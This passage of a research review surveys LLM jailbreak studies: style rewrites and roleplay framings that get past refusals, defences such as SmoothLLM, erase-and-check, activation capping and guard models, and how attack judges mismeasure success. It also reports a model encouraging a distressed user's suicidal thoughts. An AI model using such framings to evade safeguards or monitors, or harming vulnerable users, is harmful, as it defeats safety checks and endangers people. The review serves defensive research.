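Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested frames in which the model plays no character. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles:

- Adversarial Tales hides the request in a cyberpunk story and asks for a structural analysis of the plot.
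- Adversarial Semiosphere uses dense bureaucratic language and asks for a translation.
- Adversarial Hermeneutics scatters the meaning through a text that the model has to interpret.
- Adversarial Scholasticism presents the request as a theological dispute.
- Adversarial Stream of Consciousness buries it in a memoir and asks for a psychological reading of the narrator.

Across 31 models, attacks succeeded on 3.84% of the plain requests. Success on the rewritten requests ranged from 36.8% for the memoir to 65.0% for scholasticism, with the cyberpunk tale, the other narrative style, in between. The benchmark provides little evidence about character roleplay because its rules exclude changing the model's role in conversation.

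The table shows the percentage of rewritten requests that succeeded against 12 open-weight models. The last column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | All topics | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 29.3 | 26.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 59.5 | 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6 | 80.0 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.2 | 82.2 |
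| Gemma 4 31B | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 72.6 | 84.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5 | 90.7 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 79.8 | 90.5 |

An open-weight model can resist these rewrites fairly well. Qwen 3.5 27B did better than most of the closed models, which ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the three models that judged the replies by majority vote were told to mark a reply unsafe whenever they were uncertain. An interpretation of a strange story is harder to judge than a refusal, so this rule is likely to inflate the rates for rewritten requests more than for plain ones. The judges, gpt-oss 120B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, were also among the models tested. These problems could not easily turn a true rate near 4% into one above 50%, but they make small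 differences between models unreliable.

Galisai and colleagues use both of Wei's explanations to account for the failures. The odd style makes the request unlike the examples in safety training, and the analytical task gives the model another objective. Because every rewritten prompt combines the two, the benchmark can't show how much each contributes.

### Fiction that a model should write

Most roleplay is unrelated to jailbreaks. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Roleplay made up about 52% of the use of open-weight models, compared with 15% to 20% for programming. OpenRouter's customers may not resemble users in general, but a model that refused all fiction would fail a large share of open-weight users.

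Good fiction also needs characters who lie, threaten and do harm. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model scored each performance, starting from 5 points, deducting for lines that did not fit the character and adding a small bonus for longer dialogues. The average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models did worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression.

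Yi and colleagues attribute poor villain roleplay to safety training, and report that models with strong safety training did particularly badly. They compared finished models rather than one model before and after such training, so other differences between the models could explain the result. Scores fell most between flawed heroes and egoists, not at outright villainy, which suggests a general tendency to be nice rather than a reaction to danger. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, had the best villain score, 2.96.

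Attempts to restore refusal can make models refuse legitimate fiction more often. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations to undo the effect of a roleplay scenario, the refusal rate for the matched harmless requests rose by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma.

A model can also stay in the story without giving harmful help. When Lu and colleagues shifted models' activations towards the assistant, harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. Most replies still engaged with the question. In one example, Llama 3.3 was playing an environmental extremist asked how to disrupt a business. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks before the shift, and a boycott and reports to the regulator after it.

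## Defences and whether they carry over between attack classes

Random edits can make a model less likely to refuse, but they can also disable an attack. Several defences rely on the fact that changing a few characters in an optimised suffix often stops it from working, while the request before it stays readable. Roleplay prompts don't have this weakness, so they are a good test of whether protection against one class of attack extends to another.

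### Voting over edited copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses random edits as a defence, mainly against GCG, a gradient search for suffixes, which Zou and colleagues published the same year. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share *q* of the characters in each. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defender can't tell where a suffix begins. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each reply as harmful or safe. If more than half the replies are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful ones at random. Otherwise it returns a safe one.

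Let α be the probability that the reply to one edited copy is safe. The edits to each copy are independent, so the copies behave like *N* tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. The probability that *t* particular copies get safe replies and the rest get harmful ones is αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, and there are C(*N*, *t*) ways to choose those *t* copies. The defence holds if at least half the replies are safe, so its probability of success is:

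P(defence holds) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

Suppose each copy has a 0.3 probability of drawing a harmful reply, so α is 0.7, and *N* is 5. The probability of exactly three safe replies is 0.309, of four 0.360 and of five 0.168, so the majority vote is safe about 84% of the time. With 11 copies, it would be safe 92% of the time.

With an odd number of copies, voting helps only if α is above one half. If α is 0.3, voting blocks the attack 16% of the time with five copies and 8% with 11, compared with 30% for a single edited copy. With an even number, a tie counts as safe, so as few as two copies can be effective. When Robey and colleagues swapped 10% of the characters in each of two copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both models.

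Each prompt requires *N* runs of the model, and the edits also damage harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5% of characters changed lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

#### What the vote assumes

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least *k* of the suffix's characters change. α is then the probability that the random edits change at least *k* characters in the suffix. If the prompt has *m* characters, the suffix has *s* of them and the defence picks *M* positions to edit, the probability that exactly *i* of those positions fall in the suffix is:

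C(*s*, *i*) × C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*)

(The first term has *M* instead of *s* in the original paper, apparently by mistake.) The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. That is usually enough if *k* is 5 but often not enough if *k* is 10.

Real attacks don't fail so neatly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success declined gradually as more characters changed. One of their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 is:

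success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

On this curve, changing six characters reduces the attack's success rate to about 4%, but no number of changes reduces it below 1.3%. The paper therefore replaces the original assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* characters have changed. This gives a lower but more believable guarantee. PAIR's prompts, which are readable, needed more changes than GCG's to reach the same ε.

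The binomial formula also needs the value of α for a single prompt, so an average across prompts can mislead. Suppose 30% of edited copies succeed across a large set of attacks. If every attack has the same 30% chance, five votes stop 84% of them. But if 30% of the attacks always survive the edits and the rest never do, voting stops only 70%, however many copies it uses. Attacks that depend on meaning are likely to resemble the second case.

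### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes tokens instead of substituting them and has a stricter guarantee. The method needs a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

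Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request of 12 tokens, and an attacker adds a five-token suffix that fools it. Erase-and-check deletes the last five tokens, which restores the original request, and the filter flags it. The same holds for any suffix of up to *d* tokens, the most that erase-and-check deletes, however the attacker chose it. Erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to catch at least as large a share of harmful prompts under such an attack as the filter catches without one. On AdvBench requests without an attack, the filter caught 92% when it was Llama 2 and 100% when it was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

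The same argument covers tokens inserted elsewhere, but the number of checks grows quickly. For a 20-token prompt and a limit of six deleted tokens, the counts are as follows:

| Where the attacker may insert tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

The DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt to handle up to two scattered insertions and 28 seconds to handle up to six. Extra checks also give the filter more chances to flag something harmless. False alarms were still rare for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, with the Llama 2 filter passing 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT filter passing 98%. But Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the insertion could be anywhere.

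Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts. One was to check only a random 30% of the shortened versions, which caught more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes. This takes much less computation but does not provide the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only insertions. If an attacker misspells or rewords the request, no deletion can restore the original. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the plain request.

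### Why roleplay is harder to stop

When a defence changes a few letters in each copy of a roleplay prompt and takes a vote across the model's responses, the character, setting and request stay intact. The copies mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the result of the vote is mostly what the model would have done without the defence.

Deletion has a similar problem, because removing the last sentences of a story usually leaves the rest of the story, not a plain request. If the original request appears word for word in the middle, checking every continuous stretch of text would eventually isolate it. But a 400-token prompt has about 80,000 such stretches, and many roleplay prompts reword the request, so no stretch contains the original.

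*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) noted that voting over character edits gave only moderate protection against PAIR, and proposed voting over paraphrases and summaries instead. This keeps more of the model's normal performance, but a faithful paraphrase of a roleplay prompt preserves the roleplay.

#### A test on recent models

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested these defences on six open-weight models with 100 readable jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts included roleplay, personas, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases. Self-denoised smoothing, one of the defences, hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and then takes a vote. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a gibberish suffix. The table gives attack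 success rates in percent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Paraphrase voting | Self-denoised smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 62.5 | 28 | 52 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 36 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
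| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 11.5 |

No defence lowered the average attack success rate by more than three points. However, four of the models already refused every request without a defence, so the average had little room to fall, and only Granite and Phi-4 provide useful evidence. Self-denoised smoothing produced the largest improvement, halving the success rate on Granite, but it seemed to make Phi-4 more vulnerable.

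Pratap and colleagues emphasise that defences can backfire, citing the rise in Phi-4's compliance rate from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. They suggest that random characters make the text less like the requests the model learned to refuse, which fits the earlier findings that typos weaken refusals. However, the rise is weak evidence, because a p-value of about 0.03 is unremarkable among 30 comparisons. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so neither should make a model comply more often, yet DeepSeek's rate rose by 11 points with erase-and-check and Gemma's by five with the perplexity filter. Differences of this size may therefore come from randomness in the replies or from details of the test setup.

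For deletion, success was 13.16% whether erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which suggests that these attacks had no removable part at the end. The study's account of the misses is confusing. It counts some jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe, but Kumar and colleagues' rule would reject a prompt if even one version is unsafe.

### Attackers who know about the defence

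An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected were not adaptive, so an attacker who knew about the defence could presumably do more damage.

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive version of GCG. Because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM's voting step provides none, they optimised suffixes against an approximation of the defence and then tested them on the real one. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of general robustness, since a different kind of attack would not have to rely on the approximation. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM substantially reduced the success of PAIR and AutoDAN. It did not reduce the success of an attack aimed at the meaning of the reply, which succeeded at least 96% of the time.

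Erase-and-check does better within its limits, because its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. But someone who knows how a defence works often also knows which class of attack it leaves out. Here, the attacker would try something outside the guarantee, such as roleplay.

Training a model to resist attacks can also fail when the attacks adapt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies consistency training, which Wolf and colleagues used for unusual token splits, to rewritten harmful requests. It compares two forms of the training on five reasoning models, each using about 100 pairs of a plain request and a jailbreak version. Training the model's activations to match across each pair stopped nearly all attacks on most models, including attacks adapted to the defence. Training on the model's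 replies, called BCT, worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against adaptive ones.

### Keeping a model near its default character

A more direct defence against roleplay jailbreaks is to limit how far the model moves from its usual character. Lu and colleagues do this along the Assistant Axis with a method they call activation capping. They report results for two of their three models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

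Capping changes an activation only if it lies too far from the assistant. Let *v̂* be the axis as a vector of length one and τ the lowest position allowed along it. The rule is:

*h′* = *h* − *v̂* × min(*v̂* · *h* − τ, 0)

For example, let *v̂* be (1, 0) and τ be 2. An activation of (0.5, 3) is below the threshold along *v̂* and becomes (2, 3), while (2.6, 3) is above it and stays the same. Adding a constant vector in the assistant direction would have changed both.

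The researchers set τ to the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some in other roles. They applied the cap at neighbouring layers in the middle to later part of each network, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The reduction is relative, and these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds using the same kinds of test, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

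They did not report how capping affects fiction, though a cap that stops a model from taking on a villain's persona may also make the villains it writes dull. They also did not test attackers who knew about the cap, or attacks that involve no character, such as optimised suffixes.

Capping may be as useful in conversations where nobody is attacking the model. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when a user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, an uncapped Llama 3.3 eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced such behaviour in the cases they examined.

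### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that screens prompts, replies or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Llama Guard, which Wolf and colleagues used as a judge, is a common example. Screening replies has an advantage against roleplay because dangerous instructions are still dangerous when a fictional character gives them. The guard doesn't need to work out how the prompt obtained the instructions, but it must distinguish them from a harmless scene in which a character only talks about a crime, or it will block legitimate fiction.

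Guard models are also open to attack. Kumar and colleagues ran an adapted version of GCG against their DistilBERT filter, used without any deletions, and 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about defences that use a second model to judge replies or paraphrase prompts, since that model also needs protection and adds overhead.

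Pratap and colleagues tested whether monitoring a whole conversation catches attackers who spread a harmful request over four turns so that each message looks innocent. Their monitor scored the conversation after each turn. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the 2,526 successful attacks and in 15% of the other conversations, so its alarms were practically useless. This is weak evidence about purpose-built guard models, because half of the runs scored conversations by keywords and the study doesn't report the two halves separately.

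Anyone who runs the weights can remove a guard model or never install it. The same applies to SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and activation capping, which are all extra steps around or inside the running model.

### Whether one attack predicts another

A general defence would be easier to build if all successful jailbreaks shared some feature inside the model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than those combinations would produce. The extra 300 may be the unaltered requests.

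They ran the prompts on five open-weight models and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. They then trained probes to predict from these activations whether each attack would succeed. Some probes were linear, which means they looked for a single direction, and others were small neural networks that could find more complicated patterns. Half of the training examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

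To test whether the probes generalise, the researchers left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. The last column gives the range of average accuracy on these unseen methods across three types of probe.

| Model | Median attack success | Accuracy on known methods | Accuracy on unseen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | at least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | over 80% | 55–62% |
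| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | at least 70% | 41–51% |

A factor that predicts success for one method is therefore often a poor predictor for another. Ministral is the exception, perhaps because it had little safety training and many methods worked on it.

However, accuracy may overstate the problem. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures can rank a new method's prompts correctly but misplace the dividing line between successes and failures, particularly if the method nearly always works or nearly always fails. A ranking measure would show how much of the drop comes from the misplaced line. Kirch and colleagues also say that a universal feature might exist that their probes were too simple to find.

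The result is compatible with the evidence for a refusal direction, because attacks may weaken the signal along it in different ways. Unusual token splits seem to cause an early failure and roleplay causes a later one, so a probe trained to detect the first could easily miss the second.

Kirch and colleagues also adjusted the models' activations until a neural-network probe predicted that the attack would fail, which lowered average compliance from 21.0% to 4.8%. Using linear probes lowered it only to 15.2%, and a short round of safety fine-tuning on the same data to 11.8%. But none of the 100 requests in this test contained a jailbreak. The experiment shows that the probes found features that influence refusal, but it leaves open whether the adjustment would stop an unfamiliar attack.

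### How further training changes robustness

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data before using it, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of this effect depends on the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. They compared six objectives on tasks in maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and then tried five kinds of prompt-based attack, including two forms of roleplay (one of them DAN) and translation into Zulu.

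These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over all attacks and amounts of training. The margins of error are between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

| Objective | What the model learns to do | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate reference answers | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | Prefer good answers to bad ones | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
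| ORPO | Imitate good answers and prefer them to bad ones | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | Learn the task while staying close to the original model | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional | Link behaviour to a control token | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | Link bad behaviour to prompts that openly ask for it | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters little after brief training, up to about 50,000 tokens, but a great deal after 200,000 or more. After longer training on maths, the DAN prompt worked most often on the models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least often on those trained with ORPO.

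The averages support only part of this conclusion. ORPO has the lowest rate on maths, but supervised fine-tuning, which the study describes as vulnerable, has the second lowest, and KL-regularised training, which it describes as protective, has the highest. On the other three tasks, the rates barely differ between objectives. Averaging over short and long training could hide differences that appear only late in training, and DAN is only one of the five attacks, so the pattern may hold for DAN but not for the others.

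Besides its objective, ORPO also had the advantage of training examples that paired safe answers with unsafe ones, which gave it direct information about safety that supervised fine-tuning did not receive. DPO used such pairs too but did not benefit as much, which suggests that combining imitation and preference also matters. ORPO's practical gain over inoculation prompting was small. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

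The study also measured the models' character with questions about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Long training with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting made the models endorse these traits more often, while ORPO and KL-regularised training caused no significant change. But the models trained with KL regularisation had the highest attack success rate on maths, so a model's questionnaire answers can stay about the same while it is still comparatively easy to jailbreak.

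## Judging whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate is calculated from a judge's verdicts, so any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the rate. Wolf and colleagues, for example, found false alarms among Llama Guard's verdicts. Judges also differ in what they count as success. Some check only whether the model refused, while others try to measure whether the reply would help someone do harm.

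### The main kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches each reply for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text. But it counts gibberish and off-topic answers as successes, along with detailed instructions. It can also miss a real success if the model apologises first and then complies.

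A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples. The most widely used one for jailbreaks comes from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark. This version of Llama 2 13B takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, and outputs whether the reply is an example of that behaviour. Moderation classifiers look for harmful content regardless of the request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that this is a different test, because a reply can be abusive without answering the request or give a dangerous answer in polite language.

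A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge if given written instructions. It may give a single overall verdict or follow a rubric of several narrower questions whose answers are combined. JADES, a judge from 2025, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the parts of the reply that address each one. A general-purpose model may refuse to process harmful text, so Mu used an uncensored model as the judge.

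Human review is the standard for testing the other three methods, but it is slow and expensive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent their $2,500 labelling budget for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* on 1,361 replies, each scored by up to five people. Reviewers also disagree. In one of Mu's two datasets, three people labelled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

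### The StrongREJECT score

Souly and colleagues designed their judge to measure whether a reply would be useful to an attacker. A language model reads the original request and the reply, then answers three questions. Did the model refuse (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0)? How specific is the reply, from 1 to 5 (*s*)? How convincing is it, from 1 to 5 (*c*)? The score is:

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

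If a reply isn't a refusal and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, its score is (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. A non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales also scores 0, because it is no more useful to an attacker than a refusal.

Subtracting 2 from the sum of the two ratings and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. If a tester averaged the raw ratings instead, the worst non-refusal would score 1 and pass any threshold below 1. With the correct formula and a common threshold of "above 0.5", the ratings must add up to at least 7, so a reply with two 3s does not count as a successful attack.

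Under the instructions, the judge must rate a reply with no specific help as a refusal, even if it contains no refusal phrase. A judge that is unsure between two ratings must choose the higher one. The score can't establish that an answer is correct, since an incorrect answer can still be specific and convincing.

### How closely judges agree with people

To test the score, Souly and colleagues collected replies to 17 jailbreaks from four models. One was Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained to remove its refusals, which they added because few of the jailbreaks worked on the others. They took the median human score for each reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the scores from nine automatic judges. These are six of them:

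| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Rank correlation across jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judge prompt | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

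Phrase search overrated replies by almost half the scale. Its rank correlation was negative, so the jailbreaks it rated most effective tended to be ones people rated less effective. The moderation tool's average error looks tolerable only because many replies were harmless. On replies that people scored above zero, its error was 0.761.

Souly and colleagues attribute much of the overrating to jailbreaks that get past a refusal but make the model less capable. An earlier study reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the full replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

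The same team wrote the rubric and ran the comparison, so a later outside test is useful. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same general-purpose model for the five judges that need one. JADES matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next with 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by the HarmBench classifier. Judges that relied on one overall verdict did worse, which suggests breaking the judgement into parts helps.

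Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, and one of those judges was JADES. This overlap probably doesn't explain the ranking, because JADES also ranked first on the other team's dataset, where that team's own judge finished outside the top three.

A judge can agree with human labels on most replies and still raise many false alarms. The second dataset contains 330 replies that were not outright refusals, and people labelled only 73 of them as successful attacks. A judge that marked every attack as failed would therefore be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the attacks it marked as successful had failed.

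### Eight attacks and three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects results on open-weight models. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the results with a phrase search, a 2023 classifier trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives average success rates across the three models, in percent.

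| Attack | Method | Phrase search | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Translates the request into four less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | Another model refines the prompt | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | The target model rephrases the request | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in layers of fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
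| GCG | Searches for a suffix | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | Improves readable prompts by search | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP | Adds persuasive arguments | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | Shows examples of harmful answers first | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| None | Sends the request unchanged | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks as the best attack under the phrase search and the classifier, but the worst under the rubric. Much of this gap comes from replies that only translate the request back into English. These contain no refusal phrase, but they give the attacker no new information. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found 31 of this kind, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

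The judges disagreed in the opposite direction on DeepInception, with a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. Both judges scored the same replies, because the attack produced only one per request. The classifier may have missed harmful content in a story, or the rubric may have scored vivid fiction too highly. Without human labels for those replies, it is unclear which happened. The classifier isn't simply stricter, since its success rate for translation was 60 points higher than the rubric's.

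Phrase search can also undercount successful attacks. On Vicuna, the in-context attack succeeded on 44% of requests according to the rubric but only 40% according to the phrase search. At least two replies therefore contained a listed refusal phrase but still scored as harmful on the rubric.

PAP's first place under the rubric deserves some caution because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and scored the replies. On Vicuna, it gave full marks for all 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the overlap between attacker and judge may have affected the results for PAP and for PAIR, where the same model guided the search. Across the experiment, the average rubric scores are almost equal to the success rates, so the judge must have scored nearly every reply close to zero or full marks, using the nine-step scale much like a yes-or-no verdict.

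#### A different budget reverses the order

The number of attempts can change a ranking even when the judge stays the same. In the main test on Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, according to the rubric. But rewriting had up to 25 attempts per request, in five separate searches of five rounds each, while DeepInception had one.

Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five replies per request. Rewriting had led DeepInception by 32 points, but it fell to 16% while DeepInception rose to 66%. The number of replies is not the only possible cause, because the change also reduced rewriting from five starting points to one, and a single search can get stuck on an unpromising version of the prompt.

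#### One hundred replies without an attack

In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models. A request counted as broken if the judge accepted at least one of the 100 replies.

When Llama 2 answered each unchanged request repeatedly, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase search, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the rubric. In the main test, where the model answered each request only once, the rate was 0% by all three methods. Some of the new successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. Someone relying on the phrase search alone might conclude that Llama 2 will comply with any request if asked often enough.

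In an informal manual check, one author estimated the rate at about 42%. The author used no fixed criteria, so the figure is rough, but the author agreed with most of the successes marked under the rubric. The model probably gave harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests it had refused when asked once.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts a proportion *f* of harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* harmless replies is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ. With an error rate of 1% and 50 harmless replies, that chance is 39.5%.

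Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for any of these differences. They tested three small models on 50 requests, ran the full experiment only once, and did not check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels. They also say their code for rescaling scores and selecting replies still needs verification. Modest gaps in the table could easily change on a second run. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be chance, and the translated requests among the replies are a good explanation for it.

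### How judge errors change a success rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge's errors can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose a proportion α of replies are true successes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of these that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of failures that it wrongly marks as successes.

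Out of all replies, TPR × α are therefore correct detections and FPR × (1 − α) are false alarms. The measured rate includes both:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured rates are 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. To see how, write out the judge's accuracy when α is 0.5:

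accuracy = 0.5 × TPR + 0.5 × (1 − FPR) = 0.8

This simplifies to TPR − FPR = 0.6, which many pairs of error rates satisfy. A measured rate of 0.60 also requires TPR + FPR = 1.2, and a rate of 0.46 requires a sum of 0.92. Each system then has only one solution:

| | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

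The judge flags more of system B's harmful replies than the other system's, but it also flags more of B's harmless ones, perhaps because B writes longer or more dramatic answers. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each.

If a tester knows both error rates, the formula can be reversed to recover the true rate:

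α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. But the tester needs the judge's error rates for that model and attack, and the judge's developer usually reports them for other data.

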